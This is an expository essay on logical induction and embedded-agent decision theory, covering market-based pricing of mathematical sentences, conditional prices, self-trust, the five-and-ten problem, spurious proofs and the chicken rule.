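To see how, take a sequence of digits of pi so remote that the deductive process cannot settle the nth one by day n. On day n, a trader orders n shares of "this digit is even" and n shares of "this digit is not even", but only at prices extremely close to 0. One of the two sentences is false, and its limiting price is exactly 0, so the trader gets n shares of it for free. That sentence is still true in some plausible world, where the shares are worth n dollars. The highest plausible value of the trader's holdings therefore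 grows every day.

These gains are unrealized, and the shares become worthless when the deductive process refutes the sentence. The definition of exploitation still counts the gains, because it values a trader's holdings in every world that is plausible on the day of the valuation. A logical inductor therefore can't price unrefuted sentences at 0 too quickly, even when they are false.

One can relax the criterion so that constant prices meet it. According to an unpublished proof, mostly by Sam Eisenstat, any method that meets the relaxed criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one. If the proof is right, the relaxed criterion admits only additional methods that meet it for some deductive processes but not all.

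### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

A reasoner can trivially reach the right limit for every theorem by giving each sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof. Logical inductors do better on efficiently computable sequences, which are lists of sentences where a program can write the nth sentence in time polynomial in n, even if proving it would take far longer. If every sentence φ_n on such a list is a theorem, P_n(φ_n) tends to 1. If every sentence is refutable, P_n(φ_n) tends to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues call this result provability induction.

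For example, suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but arithmetic can't prove this as a general law. Arithmetic can still prove it for each individual input n, because a completed run of the program is a proof. The run on input n might not finish until day 2^n, but for large enough n, a logical inductor assigns the statement about input n a probability close to 1 by day n.

If the price of φ_n on day n kept dropping below 95 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the deductive process to settle it, collect $1 and look for the next cheap sentence. The trader would gain at least 5 cents each time and never risk more than $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checks enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the next ones.

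The theorem pairs the nth sentence with the nth day, but this choice matters little. If the whole list is efficiently computable, so are the lists of its even-numbered and odd-numbered members. The market therefore also learns to price two new sentences a day, or any number that grows polynomially. Once the market has learned the pattern, the price of φ_n also stays close to 1 on every day after n.

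Logical inductors also learn relations between lists. In the example, exactly one of the statements "the program outputs 0 on input n", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" is true for each n, though which one may depend on n. The sum of their prices on day n therefore tends to 1. If the sum kept returning to $1.10, a trader could sell one share of each for a total of $1.10 and pay out only $1 once the process had settled them. The same holds for any linear relation that a program can write down efficiently. If exactly three of every seven sentences are true, the seven prices add up to about 3, even if no one can tell which three are true.

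The consistency of Peano arithmetic is another example. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. For each n, the statement "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols" is a theorem, because one could check all the proofs of that length. The price of the nth statement on day n therefore tends to 1. But Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes the general statement that it has no proof of a contradiction of any length, so the price of that statement settles strictly between 0 and 1.

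### Digits that a trader can compute and digits that it can't

Other lists mix true and false sentences without any usable pattern. Let φ_n be the sentence that the Ack(n, n)th digit of pi is a 7, where Ack is the Ackermann function. Ack(3, 3) is 61, but Ack(4, 4) has more digits than anyone could write out. The sentences are easy to write down and a finite calculation settles each one, but presumably no efficient method predicts which are true.

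Garrabrant and colleagues call a list of provable or refutable sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if the proportion of true sentences tends to p in every infinite selection that efficient formulas can make from the list. The formulas are of the kind that traders use, so they may refer to the market's own prices. They may also give sentences fractional weights, in which case the proportion is a weighted one. If an efficiently computable list is pseudorandom in this sense, P_n(φ_n) tends to p. Assuming that the sentences about the Ackermann digits of pi are pseudorandom with frequency 1/10, the price of φ_n on day n tends to 10 cents.

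The trader in this theorem's proof would buy shares whenever the price fell to, say, 7 cents. Its purchases are one way of picking sentences from the list, so about a tenth of its shares would pay out, and on average it would collect 10 cents for every 7 it spent. It holds at most one unsettled share in total, so a run of bad luck can't ruin it. Each price is right only temporarily, because the deductive process eventually settles φ_n and the price then goes to 0 or 1.

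Now let φ_n be the sentence that the nth digit of pi is a 7. A program can compute this digit in time polynomial in n, so a trader can find it on day n and buy or sell accordingly. The correct statements ("the first digit of pi is a 3" and so on) form an efficiently computable list of theorems, so by provability induction the price of the nth statement tends to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues' summary illustrates the 10 per cent price with the nth digit, on the condition that late digits are hard to predict. A polynomial-time trader can predict them, and the body of the paper uses Ackermann digits instead.

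In 2026, a critic who otherwise builds on logical induction objected that getting the nth digit right by day n is far too much to ask of a limited reasoner. The first 99 binary digits of pi offer no known help in guessing the hundredth. The critic would expect an intelligent reasoner to notice this, give each digit a probability of 1/2 of being 1, and revise that probability after calculating the digit. The criterion does not distinguish pi from 1/3, whose decimal digits are all 3s, a pattern that a reasoner can learn from a short general argument.

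The critic is right about what the theorem requires. The requirement is modest for pi alone, because a reasoner with n^2 steps available on day n could calculate the digit. But a logical inductor must do as well on every efficiently computable list at once, including lists that take n^100 steps, and no fixed polynomial amount of time is enough for that. The criterion is therefore a poor description of how a person or a practical computer reasons, though it can still serve as an ideal for them to approximate.

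As a remedy, the critic suggests considering only traders that are simple by some measure, such as the length of the shortest program that produces them. But this wouldn't exempt pi, because short programs can compute its digits. A limit on running time would exempt pi only if it were tighter than n^2 steps, since known methods find the nth digit faster than that. Any such limit would also exclude other patterns that take as long to find.

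A correct price can also look wrong for a long time. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a block have the same truth value, which depends on whether some Ackermann digit of pi is even. If the digits are unpredictable, the price of each new sentence tends to 50 cents. By day 1,111, the last 1,000 sentences were either all true or all false, so a reasoner that gave each a probability of 1/2 would look badly calibrated.

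The theorem on bias guarantees only that, for any efficiently computable list of provable or refutable sentences, the average difference between price and truth comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. It may drift away in between. The average stays close to 0 if an efficient program can determine whether each sentence is true before the market has to price the next one. The same result holds for any part of the list that an efficient formula picks out, provided the chosen sentences are far enough apart for the program to settle each one in time.

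### Conditional prices and expected values

A reasoner often needs the probability of φ on the assumption that ψ is true. For a logical inductor, this is the usual ratio,

P_n(φ | ψ) = P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ),

except that the result can't exceed 1. The cap is necessary because early prices may be inconsistent. If "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents on day 17 and ψ costs 1 cent, the plain ratio is 1,200 per cent. If ψ has a price of 0, Garrabrant and colleagues set the conditional price to 1 by convention.

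The prices conditional on ψ form a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added to its axioms. All the theorems above therefore apply to them, with "provable" now meaning provable from the original axioms together with ψ. This result also holds for a market that adds a new assumption each day from an efficiently computable list.

This is because bets at the conditional prices can be turned into bets at the ordinary ones. Suppose ψ costs 50 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 20 cents, so that P_n(φ | ψ) is 0.4. A trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" for 20 cents and sells 0.4 shares of ψ for 20 cents. If ψ is false, all the shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. If ψ is true, the trader gains 60 cents when φ is true and loses 40 cents when φ is false, the same as if it had bought a share of φ at 40 cents. An efficient trader that exploited the conditional prices could therefore be turned into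 one that exploited the original market. Non-dogmatism helps by keeping the price of ψ from falling to 0, which would make the ratio unstable.

This argument requires plausible worlds in which ψ is true. If arithmetic refutes ψ, no such worlds remain once the refutation is on the list. The enlarged theory is then inconsistent, every market counts as a logical inductor for it, and the theorem no longer restricts the conditional prices.

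An expected value needs more than one price. Let X be a number between 0 and 1 that a formula defines uniquely, such as the output of a program that no one has finished running. Garrabrant and colleagues call X a logically uncertain variable. On day n, they divide the range from 0 to 1 into n equal steps and define the expected value as

E_n(X) = (1/n) × [P_n(X > 0) + P_n(X > 1/n) + ... + P_n(X > (n−1)/n)].

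If the four prices on day 4 are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, then E_4(X) is their average, 2.4/4, or 0.6. This average always stays between 0 and 1. The more familiar method of multiplying each possible value by its probability and adding the results could give a total greater than 1. This is because several incompatible values may have high prices until the prices reflect that X has only one value.

In the long run, these expected values behave like ordinary expectations. For each X, E_n(X) converges to the average of X over all consistent worlds, weighted by P_∞. If three efficiently computable lists satisfy Z_n = aX_n + bY_n for fixed numbers a and b, then the difference between E_n(Z_n) and aE_n(X_n) + bE_n(Y_n) tends to 0. If X_n is 1 when φ_n is true and 0 when it is false, the difference between E_n(X_n) and P_n(φ_n) also tends to 0.

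### Beliefs about the market's own prices

A program computes the market's prices, so statements about those prices are statements of arithmetic, which the market also prices. For an efficiently computable list of sentences φ_n, let ψ_n be the sentence "P_n(φ_n) is greater than 0.7". If φ_n costs 80 cents on day n, ψ_n is true. If ψ_n kept costing only 60 cents on such days, a trader could look at the price of φ_n, buy ψ_n and collect $1 after the deductive process had worked out the prices for day n.

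For this reason, the price of ψ_n tends to 1 along the days when φ_n's price is clearly above 70 cents, and to 0 along the days when it is clearly below. Garrabrant and colleagues call this introspection. "Clearly" means outside a margin around 70 cents that shrinks to zero as n grows. The theorem gives no guarantee within the margin, because a trader whose orders are continuous can't switch abruptly when the price crosses 70 cents.

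The margin is important for sentences about their own prices, like the sentence χ that would defeat any price if traders could place discontinuous orders. Fix a number p between 0 and 1, and let χ_n be the version of χ for day n and price p:

χ_n is true if and only if P_n(χ_n) < p.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P_n(χ_n) tends to p.

Take p = 0.8. If the price were 70 cents or less on infinitely many of these days, a trader could buy χ_n on those days and gain at least 30 cents a share, because χ_n would be true each time. If the price were 90 cents or more on infinitely many days, a trader could sell χ_n on those days and gain at least 90 cents a share, because χ_n would be false. A trader can follow either strategy because its trades can depend on the current price. The same argument works for any gap, so the price has to approach 80 cents. Near that value, traders can't profit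 because their trades must vary continuously with the price and can't switch abruptly from buying to selling.

The price is still either below 80 cents or not, so each χ_n has a definite truth value. By the theorem on bias, the proportion of true sentences among the first n comes arbitrarily close to 0.8 infinitely often. The market behaves roughly as if the price had an 80 per cent chance of landing just below 80 cents and a 20 per cent chance of landing at or just above it. No efficient trader can find an exploitable bias in which side the price lands on.

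A logical inductor's prices also come to match its own forecasts of its later prices. Let f(n) be a later day than n, such as 2n or 2^n, that a program can compute without taking too long. Then P_n(φ_n) comes to agree with the expected value, on day n, of φ_n's price on day f(n). Suppose φ_n costs 50 cents today, while today's expected value for its later price is 70 cents. A trader could buy φ_n and sell, for 70 cents, a bundle of shares that pays the later price. On day f(n), it would sell φ_n at that price, use the money to pay what it owes on the bundle, and keep 20 cents, apart from a small rounding error.

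By the self-trust theorem, roughly, today's price of φ_n conditional on its price being above 0.95 on day f(n) should be at least about 0.95, even if its ordinary price today is low. If the conditional price kept falling below that level, a trader could profit by buying at the conditional price and selling φ_n on day f(n) whenever its price was above 0.95.

This trust has an exception for paradoxical sentences. Let φ_n be true exactly when its price on day f(n) is below 0.5. If that later price is 0.5 or more, φ_n is false, so the market learns to give φ_n a price near 0 today, conditional on the later price being 0.5 or more. This conditional price is correct even though it differs from the later price. To allow for such cases, the exact theorem replaces the condition "above p" with a quantity that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later price passes p.

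### One sentence on one day

The theorems about lists all say that for every margin ε, there is some day N after which the price of the nth sentence on day n is within ε of its proper value. They give no upper bound on N, and in general no program can compute one, so they don't constrain the price of the thousandth sentence on day 1,000. Convergence and coherence concern individual sentences, and describe only their prices in the limit.

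Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on finitely many days. For instance, we could set every price to 0 on day 23, including the price of 1 + 1 = 2. So for any sentence φ and any day n, there is a logical inductor that gives φ a price of 0 on day n and another that gives it a price of 1, and both satisfy every theorem in this section.

The theorems may not constrain the probability that a logical inductor gives to a particular sentence, even when they apply to a list containing it. For example, "This program outputs 17 on input 32" belongs to the list of claims that the program outputs 17 on inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, all of which might be true. It also belongs to the list of claims that the output on input 32 is 1, 2, 3 and so on, of which at most one can be true. The theorems apply to both lists, but only to members that come late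 enough, and position 32 in the first list or 17 in the second may be too early.

Emmy's question is of this kind, because "A outputs left" is a single sentence and she needs a reliable price for it on the day she acts. If she has a similar choice every day, and a program can efficiently write down the sentences about these choices, the theorems apply to her choices as a list. They guarantee good prices for all sufficiently late choices, but she can't use them to determine whether today's choice is late enough or which of the lists containing it she should use.

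## What an agent must specify before it can use these beliefs

The simplest way for Emmy to use a logical inductor is to consult its prices on the day she has to act. Let A_n be her program for the decision on day n, and let U_n be the value of the result to her, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each available action a, the program calculates the expected value of U_n on the assumption that it outputs a, and then it outputs the action with the highest figure:

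A_n = the action a that maximizes E_n(U_n | "A_n = a").

To get the conditional expected value, we replace the prices in the formula for E_n(U_n) with prices conditional on "A_n = a". Suppose U_n is 1 if Emmy finds a prize behind the door she opens and 0 otherwise. If "A_n = left" costs 60 cents and "A_n = left and U_n = 1" costs 42 cents, the left door has an expected value of 0.42/0.60, or 0.7. If the corresponding prices for the right door are 40 cents and 16 cents, its expected value is 0.4, and the program outputs left. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) examines an agent of this kind that chooses between $5 and $10.

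The rule is older than logical induction. Decision theorists call it evidential decision theory, because it treats an action as evidence about its results. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that it requires a list of the actions an agent could take and, for each action a, a formal statement of the event "the agent takes action a". For a physical system, even the list can be hard to write, because the system may be able to do things that few engineers would think to include. Soares and Fallenstein cite an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillating circuit with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm instead produced a circuit that used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

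A program's possible actions are its possible outputs. But the sentence "A_n = a" has to appear inside the program A_n, so A_n must be able to describe its own text. Programmers achieve this by quining, a relative of Gödel's technique for self-reference. The program contains a template with a gap and an instruction to fill the gap with the template itself, which produces the program's full text. Demski and Garrabrant use quining to let an agent and a second program, which represents the universe, refer to each other. U_n can then be the output of a universe program that runs A_n as one of its parts.

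The market sets its prices for day n without waiting for A_n to finish, so the arrangement is not circular. A_n then reads those prices and outputs an action. Running A_n step by step includes calculating the prices, so the deductive process will normally list the result on some later day, and "A_n = left" can still cost 60 cents on day n.

### Four choices in one formula

A designer who writes this formula has made four choices. The first is to describe Emmy's action with the sentence "A_n = a", when many other sentences could describe it. The second, shown by the vertical bar, is to base her estimates on conditional prices, which become unreliable for actions that the market gives a probability near zero. The third, shown by the n in E_n, is to use the prices of day n instead of an earlier or later day's. The fourth is which past decisions can affect her estimate through the prices, which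 reflect what traders gained and lost on earlier sentences. For example, Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* describes a scheme in which an agent learns, roughly, by computing what other agents did, so what it learns depends on which agents it consults.

The indexing problem is how to make these choices so that the resulting number answers Emmy's question. The phrase is a label for these difficulties, not an established term. At least one writer on embedded agents has used it for the related puzzle of telling which part of a model a piece of data describes. The division into four is a way of ordering the difficulties, but in practice they overlap, since a different sentence may have a different price, and that price changes from day to day.

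### Several names for one choice

An agent must first specify which sentence describes its decision. We could describe Emmy's decision as a physical event (a certain robot goes through the left door), as the output of a program with a certain text, or as the value of a mathematical function that several programs might compute.

The physical description includes side effects that the others omit. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that might overheat, in a setting where some actions require more computation than others. A sentence about the output alone contains nothing about heat, so the agent would need further beliefs to connect its output to heat.

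But a physical description also includes hardware faults. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to choose the worse of its options and would choose the better one only if cosmic rays hit it. If the agent assumes that it physically takes the better option, it should conclude that it has probably been damaged, and it would pay a large sum to be reset. Assuming the sentence "A_n = right" doesn't lead to this conclusion, because the sentence is about what the program computes when nothing interferes with it.

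If the program takes in observations, the sentence must include them too. Demski and Garrabrant describe two robots, Emmy Model 1 and Emmy Model 2, with the same source code and the same experiences. They ask whether Model 1 should act as if her decisions steered both robots, and answer that it depends on where we draw the boundary around "yourself". The robots' experiences must be the same, because if Model 1 sees a light over the left door and Model 2 sees one over the right, the same program is running on different inputs. "The program outputs left when the light is on the left" and "the program outputs left when the light is on the right" are different sentences, and one can be true while the other is false.

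### Two programs with the same output

Even a sentence about a program's output may have a rival with the same truth value. Let A be Emmy's program, and let B be a version that an engineer has rewritten to run faster. Both output either 5 or 10, and they always give the same output, but nobody has proved this. Suppose the market sets these prices for the four combinations:

| | B outputs 5 | B outputs 10 |
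| --- | --- | --- |
| A outputs 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A outputs 10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Let U be 1 if B outputs 5 and 0 if B outputs 10. The expected value of U is 1 conditional on "B outputs 5", but 0.30/0.50, or 0.6, conditional on "A outputs 5". These expected values differ even though the two conditions are either both true or both false.

No trader can make a safe profit from this yet, because A and B still give different outputs in some plausible worlds, as with EVEN and ODD. Once the deductive process has listed "A outputs 5 if and only if B outputs 5", the prices of the two mixed combinations will approach 0 and the two expected values will converge.

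The deductive process might prove this equivalence by running both programs to the end. But that would also prove which choice Emmy makes, so one of her two conditions would be refutable. A proof that the engineer's changes preserve every output would be more useful to her, because it would show that the two sentences are equivalent without proving or refuting either.

The difference matters when Emmy plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of herself. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without communicating with the other. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each player gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing.

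Suppose Emmy's opponent is an exact copy of her, running the same program on the same input. The sentence "the program outputs cooperate" then describes both players' choices. A short proof shows that Emmy gets $2 if the program outputs cooperate and $1 if it outputs defect. Once the prices reflect this, she cooperates.

Now suppose the opponent runs the rewritten program B. Let q be the conditional price of the sentence "B's output matches A's", and assume that q is the same whichever action Emmy considers. If she cooperates, she expects 2q dollars. If she defects, she expects $1 with probability q and $3 with probability 1 − q, or 3 − 2q dollars overall. Cooperating is better only if q is above 0.75. At the prices in the table, with 5 standing for cooperate and 10 for defect, q is 0.6. Emmy expects $1.20 from cooperating and $1.80 from defecting, so she defects. B always matches A, so the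 opponent defects too, and each gets $1 instead of the $2 they would have received if both had cooperated.

Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who is guaranteed to match one's action 90 per cent of the time. The formula gives the same result, with an expected $1.80 for cooperating and $1.20 for defecting. But in their case the 90 per cent is a known fact about the opponent, whereas Emmy's q depends on how much the market has worked out. If the engineer published a proof that B is equivalent to A, q would rise and Emmy might start cooperating, even though neither program had changed.

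Demski and Garrabrant discuss the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over an exact copy of itself, and that this control should fall off sharply for programs that are merely similar. They ask how that would work. q measures the market's information about the connection between A and B, so it can't be used as the measure of control. The connection itself is complete even when q is 0.6.

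A price for the opponent's action alone is not enough either. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program could use a logical inductor's price for "the opponent cooperates" while it has no proof. In the table that price is 50 cents, a reasonable forecast. But Emmy needs to know how the forecast changes if she assumes that she cooperates, so she still has to choose a sentence for her own action.

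Many decision theorists would object that Emmy should defect even against an exact copy. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action causes, and Emmy's move doesn't physically affect her opponent's. If the opponent cooperates with some fixed probability p, cooperating gives her 2p dollars and defecting gives her 2p + 1. Soares and Fallenstein reply that this calculation includes cases in which identical programs act differently, which is impossible. But they accept that someone who could change one player's program between the copying and the game should make it defect. Someone writing the program that both players will run should make it cooperate. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether "my choice" means what one machine does or what a program outputs wherever it runs.

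### Beliefs about oneself

Philosophers met a similar problem with the word "I". In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry tells how he once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The sack was in Perry's own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Replacing "I" with a description, or even with his name, would not explain why he stopped unless we add that he believed it applied to him.

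Perry explains this by separating what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Two shoppers who both think "I am making a mess" believe different things, since each belief is about a different person. But they are in the same state, which is why both reach for their sacks.

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), David Lewis argues that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself, rather than to accept a proposition. He imagines two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis concludes that each god lacks a kind of knowledge that isn't knowledge of propositions, namely which properties he himself has, such as living on the tallest mountain.

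The language of arithmetic has no word for "I" or "now". Like "the shopper with the torn sack is making a mess", the sentence "the program with this text outputs left" can be about Emmy without identifying her as the one who is deciding. Even a market with perfect prices for all of arithmetic would have no price for "I am that program". Emmy uses the right sentence only because her designer wrote it into her decision rule.

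This fits Perry's account well. A price for "A_n = left" serves as Emmy's belief about herself because of its role in producing her action. A sentence about the wrong program can also play that role. If an engineer updates Emmy's program but leaves the old text in her decision rule, she will choose by estimating what follows from the output of a program she no longer runs. Quining prevents this mistake because the program builds the description from its current text.

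Following Lewis would require a market with shares in properties such as "is standing at the left door today". The market of Garrabrant and colleagues has no such shares. It is also unclear how these shares would pay out, since two copies of Emmy could use the same market when only one of them has the property.

### Identifying oneself with an algorithm

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids much of this difficulty by identifying the agent with the algorithm that makes its decisions. According to Soares and Fallenstein, it combines two ideas. The agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation, before taking its actual observation into account. And when it considers an alternative, it supposes that its algorithm has a different logical output, rather than that one piece of hardware behaves differently. Every copy runs the same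 algorithm, so the agent doesn't have to work out which copy it is.

The absent-minded driver, a puzzle that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997, illustrates the benefit. A driver's route has two exits that look the same, and at the second he won't remember having passed the first. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. He can choose only the probability p of driving on whenever he reaches an exit. Before he sets out, his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 when p is 2/3.

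When he reaches an exit, he may wonder which one it is. A driver who follows the plan always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so he might give the first exit a probability of 3/5. If he keeps that figure fixed and recalculates the best p for the rest of the journey, he gets 1/3. But a driver who uses 1/3 at both exits has an expected payoff of only 1. He should not have kept the 3/5 fixed, because it depends on the p he was changing. An updateless agent treats both exits as runs of the same algorithm. It chooses the p that maximizes 4p − 3p² and needs no probability for being at either exit.

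The agent still has to identify itself with the right algorithm. In a case Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, a researcher has obtained a trading agent's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release it only if studying the code makes him confident that the agent will pay. The agent can still rewrite itself to refuse.

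A causal agent sees no benefit in rewriting itself, because this won't change the copy that the researcher is studying. If that copy pays, the researcher will release the virus anyway, and refusing will then cost the agent $150 million instead of $100 million. If the agent is certain that the copy won't rewrite itself, it would pay $49 million to avoid the change. But if the agent regards its choice as the output of its original code, then a decision to rewrite itself is one the researcher's copy makes too. The researcher then foresees a refusal and doesn't release the virus. The agent therefore needs a sentence about the program it started with, which may differ from the program it will run afterwards.

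Updateless decision theory also eases the problem of locating a reasoner in its world. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* calls this problem naturalized induction and traces it to the leading models of induction, which don't allow reasoners to treat their own computations as processes in the world. *Naturalized induction* argues that the problem affects evidential and causal decision theory but not logical decision theories, which include the updateless one. This is plausible if the problem is to find one's own body among many similar objects. But an updateless agent still has to know which events depend on its algorithm's output and recognize the algorithm when someone has rewritten it, as the engineer did with B.

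Soares and Fallenstein report that no one has found a fully satisfactory way to formalize what would follow if an algorithm's output were different. One attempt uses a graph with both causal and logical connections, in which the agent's algorithm has its own node. It isn't clear how to represent the logical connections, so the designer must still decide whether A and B share a node. The agent must also remain uncertain of its algorithm's output while it deliberates, which is the kind of uncertainty logical induction was meant to handle.

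The claim that there is only one algorithm assumes a standard for when two programs count as the same. If they must have identical texts, renaming a variable creates a new algorithm. If they must give the same output on every input, no program can decide in general whether two programs qualify. That standard is also too loose for a program without inputs, such as A_n, which has only one output. If A_n outputs left, it counts as the same algorithm as a one-line program that prints "left". But the one-line program would print "left" whatever Emmy's reasons were, so she shouldn't treat its output as hers to choose. Requiring the same steps as well would exclude the one-line program, but it could also exclude B, which the engineer made faster by changing the steps.

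Emmy can manage without a standard by naming her choice with her own program's text and letting the market price its connections to other programs. If she meets a rewritten copy every day, provability induction can bring the price of the statement that the two programs agree close to $1. But this may not be enough to make her cooperate. Suppose that statement costs 98.5 cents, "Emmy cooperates" costs 2 cents, and "Emmy cooperates and her copy defects" costs 1.5 cents. If she cooperates, the probability that the copy also cooperates is only 0.25, so she expects 50 cents from cooperating. She expects $1 from defecting, so she defects, even though the price of agreement is close to $1.

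## Beliefs about actions the agent does not take

In that example, the market is nearly sure that Emmy won't cooperate. The prices conditional on her cooperating are ratios with a denominator of 2 cents, so an error of a cent or two in another price can reverse her decision. Her decision then helps the error persist, because an agent that never cooperates doesn't learn how its copy would have responded.

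Garrabrant's post on the two obstacles reduces this to the five-and-ten problem, a choice without an opponent. Each day, Emmy can take a $5 note or a $10 note. If she takes A_n dollars on day n, her utility is U_n = A_n/10, so the $5 note is worth 0.5 to her and the $10 note is worth 1. Her program takes the $5 note if E_n(U_n | "A_n = 5") is higher than E_n(U_n | "A_n = 10"), and otherwise takes the $10 note. Garrabrant argued that with some logical inductors, she eventually takes the $5 note every day.

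In the discussion under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), an online instalment of their survey, a reader asked why this should be hard, since people take the $10 without trouble. Demski replied with the case of a man who knows he will take the $10 and tries to imagine taking the $5. Because he isn't the sort of person who would do that, he may conclude that he would have to be blind to take the $5. This absurd belief does no harm, because he takes the $10 anyway. Emmy is in the opposite position, since she takes the $5 and has an absurd belief about the $10.

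### A bet that never pays out

Garrabrant's construction needs one trader that starts with most of the market's wealth. The criterion allows this because TradingFirm can list the traders in any computable order and gives the most weight to those near the top. Suppose the rich trader always bets that Emmy will get nothing if she takes 10.

On a typical day, "A_n = 10" costs 2 cents. The trader sells "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" until its price falls to 0.2 cents, which leaves "A_n = 10 and U_n = 0" at 1.8 cents. The expected value of taking 10 is therefore 0.2/2, or 0.1. The trader also bets that taking 5 is worth 0.5, which is correct.

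The trader gets 0.2 cents for each share of "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" it sells, and spends the money on a tenth of a share of "A_n = 10". If Emmy took 10, the trader would receive 10 cents and owe $1, a loss of 90 cents. But she compares 0.5 with 0.1 and takes 5. Both sentences are then false, so the trader neither receives nor owes anything. The next day it still has all its money and makes the same bets again.

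A trader that bets the other way is right about the $10 note, but its bets also earn nothing, so it never has enough money to correct the price. No trader makes unlimited gains from the error, so the market can still satisfy the logical induction criterion.

The theorems on provable lists don't rule this out either. "If A_n = 10, then U_n = 1" is a theorem for every n, so its price must tend to $1. At the prices above, it already costs 98.2 cents, because it is false only if Emmy takes 10 and gets nothing. As the price of "A_n = 10" falls towards zero, the theorem's price rises towards $1, however wrong the conditional price is.

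The argument assumes that the deductive process works out each day's result by the next day. Until it does, some plausible worlds remain in which Emmy took 10 and the trader lost 90 cents a share, and those possible losses count against the trader's budget. If the results come more slowly, the trader can bet less often and wait for each result before betting again.

### What a proof can correct

The rich trader is at a disadvantage in the simple version of the problem because U_n is A_n/10 by definition. "If A_n = 10, then U_n = 1" therefore has a very short proof, which the deductive process can list before Emmy has to choose. Once it does, "A_n = 10" and "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" have the same truth value in every plausible world. A small trader can then sell a share of the first for 2 cents, buy a share of the second for 0.2 cents, and keep 1.8 cents without risk.

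*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) points out that this makes Garrabrant's 2017 argument invalid as it stands. Budgeter scales down only orders that could lose money, so the small trader can order as many shares as it has time to write down. That number grows very fast and soon exceeds what the rich trader's budget can match. The two prices converge, the expected value of taking 10 goes to 1, and Emmy takes the $10. Garrabrant's conclusion may still be true. *Passing Troll Bridge* reports a strong suspicion that a suitable order of proofs could make any logical inductor settle on either note.

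In the comments on *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, cousin_it had already remarked that an agent with a provability oracle does not have this problem, so the problem might come from approximating the oracle. Sam Eisenstat agreed that provability solves the case in the post. If a logical inductor keeps its prices consistent with the logical connectives and gives probability 1 to everything already proved, Emmy takes the $10.

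But Eisenstat regarded the case as only an illustration. Decisions are harder when the agent can't prove in time what each action leads to and has to generalize from experience. Suppose the larger note is in a safe, and a slow program determines whether the safe opens. The program has opened it every day that someone has tried, but its run for today won't finish for years. No proof can correct the rich trader here. Only experience of trying the safe could, and Emmy has none if she always takes the $5.

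Another commenter asked whether the rich trader is typical of the difficulty or just a convenient example. Eisenstat answered that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to study the worst case. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones, but said that whether they do is a difficult question.

### Proofs about one's own choice

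An agent that relies only on proofs can make the same mistake without any market. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if A outputs 5, then U is x, and if A outputs 10, then U is y", where U is the number of dollars. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10.

Let S be the sentence "if A outputs 5, then U is 5, and if A outputs 10, then U is 0". Suppose Peano arithmetic proves S and the search finds the proof. A then outputs 5, so U is 5 and the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because A doesn't output 10 and an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic. So if S is provable, S is true.

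This reasoning about the program can be carried out in Peano arithmetic, so arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S". Martin Löb proved in 1955 that whenever arithmetic proves a statement of this form, it also proves S. A proof of S therefore exists, and a program with enough time to search finds it and takes the $5. S is true, but its second half is true only because Emmy never takes the $10, and she never takes it because she found a proof of S. Writers on the subject call such a proof spurious.

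The usual remedy is the chicken rule, under which an agent that proves it won't take an action immediately takes that action. The rule breaks the argument for S at the step where A doesn't output 10. If the proof of S guaranteed that Emmy would take the $5, she could prove that she wouldn't take the $10, and the rule would make her take it. So as long as arithmetic is consistent, she can never prove which note she leaves.

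Garrabrant points out a weakness in this rule. It comes from a setting in which the agent knows every consequence of what it has proved. A real proof search may find "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever finding "I take 5". The rule checks only for the plain statement, so the longer one can complete a spurious proof without triggering the rule.

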